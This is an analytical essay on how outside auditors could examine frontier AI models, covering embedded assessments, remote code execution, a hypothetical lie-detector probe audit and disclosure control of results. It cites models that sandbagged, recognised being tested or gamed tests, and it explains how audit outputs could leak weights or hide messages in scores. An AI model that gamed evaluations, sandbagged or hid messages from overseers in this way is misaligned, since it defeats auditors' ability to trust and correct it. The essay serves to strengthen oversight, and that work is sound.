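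| Question | Recommendation | Terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What can auditors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment | Alignment and safeguards, divided among four organisations |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as comparable employees | Selected models and records; for Apollo, pre-approved employees |
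| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Four months (Apollo) or six weeks (Transluce) |
| When do they come? | They are always there, and investigate further after serious incidents or major changes | At times settled with OpenAI |
| On what terms? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all settled in advance | OpenAI vets Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access |
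| What becomes public? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with a narrow right to redact | Two reports from Apollo and one from Transluce, both subject to redaction requests |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board; a government body if they fail to act | For Transluce, OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

The two arrangements differ most in how they handle requests for more access. The GovAI proposal requires the developer to justify a refusal to the auditor, while at OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more access and the company decides. Because one finding often determines what to look at next, the rule for later requests may matter more than the access granted at the start.

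Continuous assessment would also help auditors keep up with changes at the company. A company can change its monitors or start a new training run in the middle of a six-week visit, and it may have stopped using a model by the time the auditors' report on it appears. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic visits only as a temporary measure. They also list unannounced visits as an option. These would make it harder for a company to put things in order beforehand, though auditors who are always on site would have much the same effect.

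The proposal also asks the developer, after publication, to issue a public response saying which recommendations it will adopt and how, and then to report on its progress. Without this follow-up, the auditors could find the same weakness every quarter.

Most of this is based on reasoning and precedents from other industries, because the only embedded assessments to learn from were the two short visits. Nobody has yet compared continuous assessments with periodic ones, or measured how many more problems auditors find when they can talk to staff.

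The AI Evaluator Forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for their credibility. Transluce will use the forum's AEF-1 standard, which covers minimum operating conditions for evaluators, to document in its final report the terms it worked under. If other assessors did the same, readers could compare arrangements at different companies without piecing the terms together from announcements and news reports.

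### Is it better to be in the building?

Charnock and colleagues think auditors could in principle work remotely, as some employees do, but prefer on-site work, partly because it allows stronger physical security. The company can supply the devices, keep them in the building and limit what auditors take away. A developer that would never let activations reach an outside laptop might let an auditor study them on a machine in its own office.

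These controls protect files better than ideas. On-site auditors are likely to come across secrets unrelated to their task, for instance on a whiteboard or in a conversation over lunch. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising auditors, seating them away from unrelated work, and writing cooling-off periods into their contracts. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts. Cooling-off periods delay a leak to a rival, but they may also deter good candidates, because the people best able to audit a leading developer are often those its rivals want to hire.

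Supervision also conflicts with the auditors' need to keep their tests secret. Transluce will be able to use some of its own tools and tests, but on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. This hardly matters for a review of OpenAI's own tests, but it matters much more for a hidden set of sandbagging tests or a new deception probe, which the auditor may want to reuse on a later model.

The richer context is probably the strongest reason to work on site. The blue team in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game had a probe that pointed to the right model, but couldn't tell what the probe was detecting. An engineer who knew how the developer had trained the model might have settled the question quickly. Staff can also explain why a training run restarted or whether a strange transcript came from a known bug, and auditors can learn from what employees take for granted. But auditors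 who share an office with a team for months may come to see its problems as the team does. Rotating them would reduce this risk, but the new auditors would lack some of the familiarity that made the previous ones useful.

An assessment takes up company engineers' time and may uncover misconduct that damages the company's reputation or exposes it to legal action. Charnock and colleagues recommend template contracts, a dedicated contact person and an agreed procedure for when the law requires auditors to disclose their findings. They also think access can save time. The investigation into the Hugging Face incident could have started faster if access arrangements and people who knew OpenAI's systems had already been in place.

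An assessor's dependence on the company is harder to fix by contract. OpenAI chose the four organisations, and it decides on requests for more access during Transluce's pilot. Every assessor knows that a follow-up depends on the company's goodwill, and Transluce is already planning one. Apollo complained in public, which shows that an assessor can resist this pressure, but Chen's reply suggests that doing so has consequences. Inspectors also work inside nuclear plants and banks, but they have a legal right to be there. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight on the grounds that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate the strongest models, and has offered third-party assessors instead. That argument would be more convincing if assessors could get the records they need without the company's permission.

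## How can an auditor run code on a model it cannot copy?

Remote execution lets an auditor use the developer's computers from elsewhere. The auditor writes a program, the developer runs it on the machines that hold the model, and the auditor receives only the results. Social scientists and medical researchers have analysed confidential records this way for years.

### Sending code to confidential records

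LIS, a data centre in Luxembourg, collects household surveys from many countries and converts them to a common format. LIS's *Our Data* lists 1,060 income datasets from 54 countries and 140 wealth datasets from 25. Researchers can't download the datasets, so they send programs to LISSY, a job system that LIS had launched by 2002 (Gornick, 2014, *Luxembourg Income Study*).

A LISSY user writes a program in R, SAS, SPSS or Stata and submits it through a web page or in a plain-text email. The program refers to each file by an alias, such as lu04h for Luxembourg's 2004 household file. According to LIS's *Job Submission*, results usually arrive within minutes. Because the datasets share a format, a program written for one country's data should need few changes to run on another's.

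LISSY automatically checks each program before running it and each result before sending it. Some commands, such as Stata's "list", which would print individual records, trigger an alert, and staff then review the job by hand. The system also holds back very long results. To find bugs, users can test their programs on their own computers with small artificial samples, but LIS warns them not to draw conclusions from those samples.

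OpenSAFELY offers a similar service for the records of English family doctors. A team at the University of Oxford leads the work on the software, and NHS England controls the data. The software runs inside the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two largest suppliers of electronic health records to the NHS, whose systems cover millions of patients. Researchers never see the records, even with names removed, because someone could still find a celebrity's whole medical history by searching for facts that are already public.

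To use OpenSAFELY, a researcher first writes a program and tests it on dummy data with the same structure as the real records. Once the program runs to the end, OpenSAFELY puts it in a container with all the software it needs and runs it on the real records. The researcher can then view the tables, graphs and log files in a secure area. Nothing leaves that area until at least two trained people have checked it.

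Every run appears in a public log that shows who requested it, what it did and when. Researchers can keep their code private while they develop it, but have to publish it with their results. If they abandon the project, they have to publish the code within 12 months of running any of it on real records. An audit could use the same rules, including the delay, which would keep new probes private for a while.

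Debugging is one difficulty. RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023) include a question about whether arm's-length access makes it harder. A program can run without errors on dummy records and still give nonsense on real ones, for instance if some clinics entered heights in inches. The researcher then has to work out the cause from log files and summary tables. OpenSAFELY pairs new outside users with experienced researchers, who give very intensive help at first. An auditor with one week before a release would need to know the system already.

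Someone at the same discussion asked whether the approach would suit non-personal data that a private company owns. That description fits a closed model. Relying on companies to host the records can also put access at risk. In January 2026, research access to Optum's data was closed while Optum and NHS England settled the funding.

An auditor can also combine remote execution with visits. At FDZ-IAB, a German centre for labour-market data, every contract for on-site work includes remote execution, according to its manual *Data usage with JoSuA (Job Submission Application)*. An embedded auditor could likewise keep running checks remotely after leaving the developer's offices.

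### Turning an experiment into a graph

The closest equivalent for language models is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service developed at Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers use it through NNsight, a free Python package. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the design.

Suppose a researcher wants to copy an activation vector from the sentence about Oakland into the sentence about Dallas, and see whether the model now prefers "Sacramento" to "Austin". The experiment goes through six steps:

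1. The researcher's computer downloads a skeleton of the model, which has the names and sizes of the layers but no weights.
2. The researcher writes a few lines of Python. They take the vector at the last word of the Oakland sentence from layer 40, put it in the same place in the Dallas sentence, and save the score for "Sacramento" minus the score for "Austin".
3. NNsight records these lines as a graph instead of running them. Connections called getters carry values out of the model into the researcher's operations, and setters carry the results back in. NNsight can also check the sizes of the vectors at this stage, which catches some mistakes early.
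4. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to the NDIF server, which already has the model in memory.
5. The server weaves the graph into the model's own computation and runs the two together. If the model is too big for one machine, each part of the server gets the whole graph but only a slice of the weights.
6. The server returns only what the researcher marked with "save", in this case a single number.

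The graph can't contain loops. For example, a researcher can't use the output of layer 40 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 40 depends on layer 10.

Sharing a server also saves time with larger models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran the same experiments on NDIF and on a dedicated machine, using models of 125 million to 66 billion weights. On the dedicated machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF had negligible loading time and added a roughly constant communication delay, so it was faster for models of 3 billion weights or more.

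Petals, an earlier system, sends activations to the user's computer, which changes them and sends them back. NDIF keeps the activations on the server, which made it much faster than Petals in experiments that change activations. A closed model would also need to keep them on the server, for secrecy.

NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B and an image generator among the available models. Researchers can also request other open models, including checkpoints. Sixteen researchers piloted a European version, working on models including GPT-2 and a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. *eDIF* (2025) reports that the platform was stable throughout the pilot.

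NDIF doesn't offer closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt the design without giving up secrecy, but a developer couldn't safely install it unchanged. NDIF gives users a copy of the weights so that they can't damage the original for others, but a copy reveals just as much as the original. The skeleton in the first step would also reveal the architecture before the auditor had run anything.

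### A faster tool with fewer options

The UK AI Security Institute's vLLM-Lens is an add-on for vLLM, a popular program for running language models quickly. It works only on the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. A user can record this vector at chosen layers or steer the model by adding another vector to it. The user has to edit the tool's source code to do anything else.

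*vLLM-Lens* reports a speed test in which the tool recorded one layer's activations while a 30-billion-weight model wrote 1,000 replies. The tool was 8 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face software and 11 times as fast as the version of NNsight then available for vLLM. It was about 20 percent slower than vLLM without any recording. An unreleased version of NNsight was just as fast as the tool on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. The developers had tuned their tool on the same computing cluster, which may have favoured it.

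The test on larger models is more relevant to audits because some problems may appear only in large models. The developers cite a 2026 study that found signs that Kimi K2.5 recognized when it was being tested and that GLM-5 gamed its tests, but no signs of either in smaller models. In their own test, the developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples of role-play. This took about two minutes on Gemma 3 27B and less than four and a half on Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights and ran on 16 GPUs.

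Computing time is therefore unlikely to stop a developer from running an outsider's probe. Agreeing on the code, checking it and debugging it will probably take much longer than running it.

### A lie detector for a closed model

In a hypothetical audit that uses only existing techniques, an auditor wants to know whether a closed model's lies can be detected from its activations. The developer has agreed to run the auditor's program but wants to hide the model's architecture.

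The auditor starts with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a single GPU. The program trains and tests a lie-detection probe on activations from a middle layer, averaged over each reply.

This program already depends on the architecture. The auditor has to write the layer's name, which differs between models. In nnsight's examples, the middle layer of GPT-2 is "model.transformer.h[6]", while Llama's layers are under "model.model.layers". The auditor also has to choose a layer number (16 out of 32 for this Llama model) and may have hard-coded the vector's length (4,096).

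The developer can remove these details with a mock interface, which gives the auditor a short list of standard commands, such as "residual stream, halfway up, reply tokens only", and a stand-in for the model that accepts them. On the real system, the developer's engineers connect each command to the corresponding part of the closed model. LISSY's aliases serve a similar purpose for survey files.

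| What the program needs | What it would reveal | What the interface can offer |
|---|---|---|
| The name and number of a layer | Number and type of layers | Depth as a fraction, such as 0.5 |
| The length of the activation vector | Width | Code that adapts to any length, or vectors compressed to a fixed length |
| The position of the reply in the text | How the model splits text into tokens | A command that selects the reply |
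| Error messages | Potentially any of these | Standard error codes |

A stand-in that returns random vectors is enough to check that the program runs, but an open model behind the same commands would be more useful because the auditor can also check that the probe detects lies. The stand-in should use several vector lengths, so that the auditor finds any code that works with only one.

Standard commands are realistic for this task because nearly all current language models have a residual stream. The vLLM-Lens test covered models from five developers. But a model with an unusual structure might have no clear equivalent of "halfway up", and the auditor couldn't tell that from a standard name. The developer should at least disclose when a command is only an approximation.

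Next, the auditor has to collect new examples of lies. Whether a reply is a lie depends on which facts the model has learned, and the closed model has learned different facts from Llama, so the auditor can't reuse Llama's lies. The auditor can collect new ones through ordinary text access, by asking each question once normally and once with an instruction to deceive. If the model has learned the answers to 1,600 of 2,000 questions and lies about 1,000 of those, the auditor can pair each lie with an honest answer to the same question.

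The auditor then sends the examples and the program to the developer. There, the program has to fit a new probe to the closed model. It fits one at each of several depths, compares them on held-out examples, and keeps the best.

The probe should stay on the server, because its length would reveal the model's width. But the developer could then train the model against the probe. The developer could agree to delete the probe after the audit, but the auditor would have to trust that promise unless the whole job ran in an enclave.

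Finally, the program applies the probe to the test transcripts. Suppose there are 1,000 transcripts of 200 tokens each and the model is 8,192 wide. At two bytes per number, the activations take up

1,000 × 200 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 gigabytes

These stay on the server. The auditor gets 1,000 scores, which take up four kilobytes at four bytes each.

### When the result makes no sense

Suppose the AUROC comes back as 0.52, barely better than chance. The model may not represent lies in a way this probe can find, but it's also possible that the program averaged over the wrong tokens or that the developer's engineers mapped "halfway up" to the wrong layer. With an open model, the auditor could look at a few vectors to find out, but with a closed one, the auditor has to plan tests for these errors in advance.

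One such test is a probe for something obvious, such as whether the reply is in French. If that fails too, the fault is probably in the program or the interface. The auditor can also shuffle the "lie" and "honest" labels and check that the score falls to about 0.5. A higher score would suggest that the test included examples used for fitting. The developer could also run the same package on Llama 3.1 8B on its own server. Since the model is the same, any difference from the auditor's result would have to come from the setup.

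Error messages are harder to handle. If the auditor had left 4,096 in the code, the program would crash on the closed model. PyTorch, the underlying software, normally reports both sizes when they don't match, so the message would also reveal the closed model's size, 8,192. Standard error codes would avoid this leak but make the bug harder to find. The developer could instead have an engineer read the full message and explain the problem to the auditor.

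How much trouble this is worth depends on how secret the architecture is. Carlini and colleagues found the widths of commercial models using only ordinary customer access, and an auditor who can send any program could send one that returns the length of a vector. The mock interface protects against accidents and casual curiosity, but a determined auditor could get around it unless the developer also controls the results. If the auditor has signed a confidentiality agreement, it may be better to reveal the width and save several days of debugging.

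### Who approves the code?

Private companies have already let outsiders run code on data the outsiders couldn't see. PySyft, a free software library from the non-profit OpenMined, lets a researcher propose a calculation and, if the data's owner approves it, receive only the answer. Bluemke and colleagues described a plan to use PySyft on Twitter's and Microsoft's recommendation algorithms under the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that projects followed in 2023 with Twitter, Microsoft's LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion.

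Dailymotion put a dataset on a secure server. The dataset linked each video's title, tags and other details to how strongly the algorithm had recommended it. The company gave researchers mock data, which they used to write their code. They then sent Dailymotion a research question, the code and an explanation of how the code would answer the question. The company reviewed these before letting the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

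The arrangement avoided the lengthy legal review that sharing the data would have required, which makes it attractive for audits on a deadline. But the analysis was much simpler than probing a language model. The researchers studied a record of past recommendations and couldn't feed the algorithm their own inputs. They also depended on Dailymotion to supply a complete and accurate dataset.

In every deployment up to that point, the owner could refuse any question. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research they would rather decline. Bluemke and colleagues describe technical ways to divide control so that a calculation needs approval from several parties. For an audit, one of these parties could be an independent reviewer who checks the code for leaks and has no stake in the findings. The developer could still object that a particular program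 was unsafe, but would have to persuade the reviewer.

A developer who reads the code also learns what the auditor is looking for. For example, if a program compares the model's activations with and without the words "this is a test", the developer can infer that the auditor is studying how the model responds to being told it is being tested. OpenMined is working on ways to keep researchers' code private, but a developer would then have to run code that none of its staff had read.

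### Free code or a fixed menu?

The developer can avoid reading the auditor's programs by deciding in advance which operations the auditor may use. Existing systems range from allowing almost any operation to allowing only a few.

| System | What the user can submit | Main safeguard | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool | Any code | Only the company's own researchers use it | Each user needs a separate copy of the model |
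| OpenSAFELY | Data queries and statistical programs | The user never sees the records, and people check the results | Harder debugging |
| LISSY | Statistical programs without banned commands | Automatic checks, with manual review of suspicious jobs | No view of individual records |
| NDIF | Graphs of PyTorch operations | The graph can't permanently change the model | Some extra delay; open models only |
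| vLLM-Lens | Requests to read or steer the residual stream | Other operations aren't available | No access to other internals without editing the tool |

vLLM-Lens has a short menu because its developers wanted speed, not secrecy, but the same design could serve both.

Arbitrary code is hard to vet because a program can leak the weights without ever referring to them. Take the toy model from earlier, whose last layer W has weights (2, 1) for "Austin", (1, 1) for "Houston" and (0, 1) for "Sacramento". If a program applies this layer to the vector (1, 0), the scores are 2, 1 and 0, which is the first column of W. If it then applies the layer to (0, 1), the scores are 1, 1 and 1, which is the second column, so two calls are enough to copy the whole layer.

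At a width of 8,192, the program needs 8,192 such vectors, and one short command can create them all. Applying the last layer to unusual vectors is also normal. The nnsight documentation includes an example that applies it to activations from the middle of the model, to see which word ranks highest at that point. Unless a reviewer banned the call, which would block this standard method, they would have to check where every vector came from.

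A list of banned commands, like LISSY's, wouldn't catch this. NDIF's graphs are safer than ordinary programs in one respect, because a graph made only of arithmetic on activations contains no instruction to open a file or a network connection. But NNsight supports all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations, and a reviewer who approved each one separately still wouldn't know what they can do together.

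With a fixed menu, the developer's security team can examine a small number of operations once and then let every approved auditor use them. The team doesn't have to read anyone's code, so the auditor reveals less about the test. A thief who stole the auditor's password could also do less with it. But a menu that let the auditor replace the activations just before the last layer and see every output score would still be unsafe, because the trick with (1, 0) would work almost as well as before.

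The menu also determines which problems an auditor can find. Reading one layer may be enough for a lie detector, since Goyal and colleagues got most of their improvement from a single layer. But a menu limited to reading and steering would have ruled out the fine-tuning that exposed Cedar, the sandbagging model. Developers also wouldn't have listed a tool like Lindsey and colleagues' interpretable second model before it was invented.

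The best compromise is probably a menu for routine work and a separate procedure for everything else. The menu should include probes, steering and fine-tuning on the auditor's examples. For other methods, the auditor would submit code to the independent reviewer, who would have to answer within a few days. Approved code would run on a separate copy of the model with no network connection and a strict limit on the size of the results. A trillion-weight model took 16 GPUs in the vLLM-Lens test, so running an extra copy for a few hours would be a small expense for a company that trains frontier models.

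Auditors should also be free to publish a list of what they asked for and didn't get, as in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI. Here, the list could name each operation they asked to run but couldn't.

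## Which results may leave, and who checks them?

Remote execution keeps the model on the developer's machines, but the auditor still needs the results, and someone has to decide which ones may leave. Statistical agencies call this kind of checking statistical disclosure control. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), written for British government statisticians, says a disclosure occurs when someone learns something new about another person or organisation from released data. A checker therefore has to consider what a reader could work out by combining a result with other information.

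### Small groups, big companies and subtraction

The simplest rule sets a minimum number of people or companies behind each published figure. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two companies with a combined turnover of £1,000,000. If company A's turnover is £400,000, it can subtract that from the total and learn that its rival's is £600,000. With a third company in the total, A learns only what the other two earn together. The minimum is therefore at least three, but data owners choose anything from 3 to 30, and the UK's Office for National Statistics uses 10. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) sets the minimum at three, but for figures based on tax data raises it to 10 for a state and 100 for a ZIP code.

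A large group doesn't help if one member accounts for most of the total. Suppose an industry's sales are £100 million, of which the largest company has £60 million, the second £37 million and fifty small ones share the remaining £3 million. The second company can subtract its own sales and estimate its rival's at £63 million, which is only 5 percent too high. The bureau's "p% rule" prevents this. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the bureau releases the total only if

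X − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p/100) × x₁

If p were 10, the small companies would need at least £6 million between them, so this total would fail. The bureau keeps the real value of p secret. For data from before 1992, it uses a different dominance rule, under which the two largest companies may not account for more than a secret percentage of the total.

Two results can pass all these tests and still reveal one person's data when compared. Suppose a firm's 11 employees earn £40,000 on average, and the 10 who are under 60 earn £37,000 on average. Both groups meet a minimum size of 10. But the salaries total 11 × £40,000 = £440,000 for everyone and 10 × £37,000 = £370,000 for the younger staff, so the one older employee earns £70,000. Rounding both averages to the nearest £10 would still reveal that salary to within £105. Rounding to the nearest £1,000 would widen the margin to £10,500 either way, giving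 real protection but making the averages less useful.

The Census Bureau calls the group left over after a subtraction an "implicit sample" and generally applies the same tests to it, so the older employee would fail them because that group has only one member. Researchers must also check their earlier requests and other published data for such groups, though the bureau acknowledges that tracking every past release may be impossible.

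The same arithmetic works on activations. An auditor might receive the average activation vector over the 500 tokens of a dialogue, and later the average over the first 499. The auditor can then multiply each average by its number of tokens and subtract to get the last token's vector exactly, even though the developer agreed to release only averages.

### Fixed rules or trained judgement?

Under a rules-based system, a table with a cell below the minimum cannot be released. Under a principles-based system, the minimum is a starting point, and a trained checker decides whether the result is safe. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of rare cancers. A count of two or three cases for the whole UK is often safe to publish because nobody could work out who the patients are, but the same count for a small district might identify them. They lean towards the principles-based approach because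 fixed rules block harmless results and can give checkers false confidence in harmful ones. However, this approach takes more time and skill, and two checkers may disagree.

Software can do part of the checking. SACRO, a British project on semi-automated checking, produced a toolkit that tests results as the researcher creates them. The researcher chooses how to fix a problem, and a human checker approves the choice. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) explains that earlier, purely rule-based tools could not handle some weaknesses, including subtraction. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* gives the rules for each class of statistic and advice on judging requests for exceptions.

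Model audits have no such guide yet. Probe scores and accuracy figures are standard enough for fixed rules, but a new interpretability method could produce results that the rules don't cover, and someone would have to decide whether those may leave.

### When harmless answers add up

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that a large enough collection of roughly correct answers reveals the data behind them. Suppose a file holds one yes-or-no entry per person, and its owner will say how many entries in any chosen group are "yes", with an error of at most E. An attacker who asks about every possible group can recover all but 4E of the entries.

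The attacker does this by finding any made-up file whose counts all fall within E of the answers. Some people may be a "yes" in the real file and a "no" in the made-up one. The true count for this group is its full size, and the made-up count is zero. Both are within E of the same answer, so the group contains at most 2E people. The opposite mistake also affects at most 2E people. If the file covers 1,000 people and the answers are off by up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 entries right.

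Nobody could ask about every group that can be formed from 1,000 people, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. But Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack that recovers nearly all of a file of n people by asking about roughly n(log n)² randomly chosen groups, if the errors are well below √n. The owner therefore has to add substantial errors or limit the number of answers.

At the Census Bureau, an officer may approve up to 5,000 estimates from one sample, provided the sample has at least 30 people or companies for each estimate. A study of 60,000 companies could therefore release up to 2,000 estimates without going to the bureau's Disclosure Review Board. Reporting only whether an effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant generally doesn't count towards the limit.

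Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, adds errors in a controlled way. Let M be a procedure that computes an answer and adds random noise, and let D and D′ be any two files that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε means one person's record barely affects what anyone sees. At ε = 0.1, one record can make any result at most about 11 percent more likely. For a simple count, the usual method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, so the published count is off by about 10 on average. An error that size hardly matters in a count of 50,000 but makes a count of 12 useless.

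The cost of several answers adds up:

ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

This lets the owner keep a running budget. Someone who asks the same question 100 times at ε = 0.1 can average out most of the noise, but that uses up a budget of 10, and the owner can refuse to answer long before then.

The Census Bureau adopted this approach for the 2020 census, but a Department of Commerce order has since prohibited it. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which took effect in June, bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any of their statistical products. The agencies must rely on "coarsening", such as rounding and grouping, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that noise had raised concerns about accuracy, and that outside researchers at the data centres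 may still use other methods in their own reports. APDU (2026), an association of people who use public data, objects that the order leaves the agencies with two of the oldest and crudest methods.

The order doesn't change the law or the mathematics of reconstruction. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that the bureau's acting director said the law still forbids publishing data that would let someone identify people by reconstructing the file. Because the order rules out noise, the agencies will probably have to publish less detail.

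### When the result is itself a model

Researchers increasingly want to take machine-learning models they have trained on confidential records out of secure data centres. These models can have thousands or millions of weights, which a checker can't read as they would a table. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that British centres had no mature process for checking such models and relied partly on manual review that was probably unsuitable. It also warns that a model may be unsafe even if a checker sees nothing wrong with it.

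Some kinds of model store training records, so anyone who gets the model file gets those records. Others reveal them indirectly. In a membership inference attack, someone tests whether the model behaves differently on a particular person's record than on records it wasn't trained on. If the model was trained on patients in a cancer drug trial, a successful attack reveals that the person was in the trial.

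GRAIMATTER, a British project on releasing models from secure centres, produced recommendations for researchers, data owners and the centres. It distinguished three risks: honest researchers who don't know that their model contains personal data, dishonest researchers who hide data in the model file, and outsiders who attack the model after release. It recommended that applicants describe these risks when they seek ethical approval, before they train a model. It also recognised that making a model safe tends to make it less accurate.

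The SACRO-ML software runs simulated attacks on a trained model to measure how much they reveal, according to *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022). It can also warn researchers before they spend weeks training a model that can't leave the research environment. If every model had to stay inside, other researchers couldn't reproduce the results.

The centres still have no settled answer. The Safe Researcher Training (2025) slides for British researchers call checking these models a "developing area", tell researchers to work with the centre's support team, and warn that some models can't be released to the public.

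An auditor's probe is also a trained model, though a very small one, so the SACRO-ML approach would suit it well. Before allowing a new type of result to leave, a checker could try to reconstruct secrets from the same type of result on an open-weight model, where a successful attack would do no harm. A failed attack would not prove that the release was safe, since a better attack might still succeed, but the checker would learn more from it than from reading the numbers.

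### Counting the bytes of a probe study

Suppose an auditor studies 3,000 dialogues of 500 tokens each on a model with a width of 8,192, and every number takes two bytes. The amount of data that leaves depends on where the program stops.

| Result released | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One layer's activations for every token | 3,000 × 500 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 24.6 GB |
| One average vector per dialogue | 3,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 49 MB |
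| The trained linear probe | 8,193 × 2 bytes | 16 KB |
| One score per dialogue | 3,000 × 2 bytes | 6 KB |
| Overall accuracy | One number | A few bytes |

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 1.5 terabytes. An auditor who received only the 6 KB of scores from each study would have to repeat it about 250 million times to receive as many bytes as the model contains. A thief might accept a compressed copy with half a byte per weight, but receiving that many bytes would still take about 62 million studies.

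This protection doesn't depend on how clever the auditor is, because 6 KB of results can't contain more than 6 KB of secret information. The developer can also keep a running total of the bytes released. If all of a model's auditors together received less than a gigabyte, the developer could be confident that nobody had reconstructed a full copy from audit results. The raw activations from a single study would exceed that limit, but 160,000 sets of scores would fit within it.

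But the harm a release does depends on more than its size. Some combinations of results, such as activations from both sides of a linear layer, reveal far more of the weights per byte than others. Many of a developer's secrets are also tiny. The model's width fits into two bytes and its number of layers into one, and a few hundred words about a training method take up less space than the scores. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for a company that sells secure computing, say even the size of the weights can be sensitive.

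Rounding the numbers in the trained probe wouldn't hide how many there are, which reveals the model's width. The auditor's code can also reveal secrets. The Census Bureau checks programs before researchers publish them, including comments such as "Only a few observations were dropped here". An audit script that mentions "layer 40 of 80" would need the same check.

### Hiding a secret in a permitted number

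A program designed to leak information can hide it in permitted results. Suppose the developer allows scores with four decimal places. The program computes real scores of 0.83 and 0.12 for the first two dialogues, then reports 0.8381 and 0.1292. The extra digits, 81 and 92, give the model's width, 8192. Because the first two digits of each score are real, the scores still separate lies from honest replies almost as well as before, and a checker would see nothing odd.

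Two digits hidden in each of 3,000 scores could carry about 2.5 KB, enough for roughly 400 words of English. That is too little to leak the weights, but it could be enough to describe how the model was built. Someone could do this without the auditor's knowledge by tampering with the software the auditor uses.

Rounding scores to two decimals removes the extra digits, but the program could still hide one bit in each score, or 375 bytes altogether, by choosing between 0.83 and 0.84, for example. If the developer released only "lie" or "honest" for each dialogue, the program could encode a message by mislabeling selected dialogues. Releasing only the overall accuracy leaves almost no room for a message, but then the auditor can't see which lies the probe missed.

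A fixed menu of operations also helps here, because a program that can read only one layer's activations has little secret information it could hide in its results. For linear probes, a checker could go further by fitting and applying the probe with standard code. The auditor would then supply only the dialogues and labels, and would have no code of their own in which to hide a message.

### Can differential privacy protect one model?

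Differential privacy works when the secret is one record and the finding concerns thousands of records. In an audit, the model is both the secret and the subject of the finding. Applying differential privacy to the whole model would therefore require the audit to give nearly the same results for any two models, even if only one of them is safe.

If a test passes a safe model 90 percent of the time, then at ε = 0.1 it must also pass every other model, including a dangerous one, at least 0.9 / e^0.1 ≈ 81 percent of the time. To pass the dangerous model only 10 percent of the time, the test would need an ε of at least ln 9, or about 2.2, for a single yes-or-no answer. Over 3,000 such answers, ε would add up to about 6,600, which provides no protection.

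The developer could instead define D and D′ as models that differ in one weight, but this would only protect individual weights, which are useless to a thief who wants billions of them together. Noise without a formal guarantee may still make copying harder, but Li and colleagues overcame small errors by collecting more data, so a developer who relies on noise also has to limit the number of results it releases.

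Differential privacy suits audits that use real customers' conversations. Suppose an auditor wants to know in what share of 3,000 conversations, each from a different customer, a probe flags deception. One conversation can change that share by at most 1/3,000. At ε = 0.1, the noise would average 1/(3,000 × 0.1), or about a third of a percentage point. The developer could protect each customer this way while barely changing the result, but would need other methods to protect the model.

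### Who should check?

A developer that checks an audit of its own model has a stake in the results, whereas a government statistician who checks a table on wages usually has no stake in whether wages rose. The developer could call an embarrassing result confidential, or ask for clarifications until the model was already on sale. It would also see the results of the auditor's tests and might guess from them what the tests were. Bucknall and colleagues argue that without privacy for auditors, outsiders can't fully trust the auditors' independence or results.

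Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that outside access also depends largely on the developer's discretion. OpenAI can request redactions to its assessors' reports. A company that controls what goes in, what comes out and what the auditor publishes can block a finding at any of these three stages.

The developer knows best which details a competitor could use, so it should help write the rules before the audit starts but have little say over individual results afterwards. For example, the two sides could agree that the auditor will receive 3,000 scores with two decimals and one accuracy figure. Someone can then check that the results match this format without knowing whether the finding is good or bad.

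Trask and colleagues describe a procedure for secure enclaves that makes this separation possible. Both sides must approve the program before it runs, and they can choose beforehand to send the result to only one side. A developer could therefore approve a program and never see what it found. But only the auditor would look at the numbers, so the developer would have to rely on the approved code and the byte limit to prevent hidden messages.

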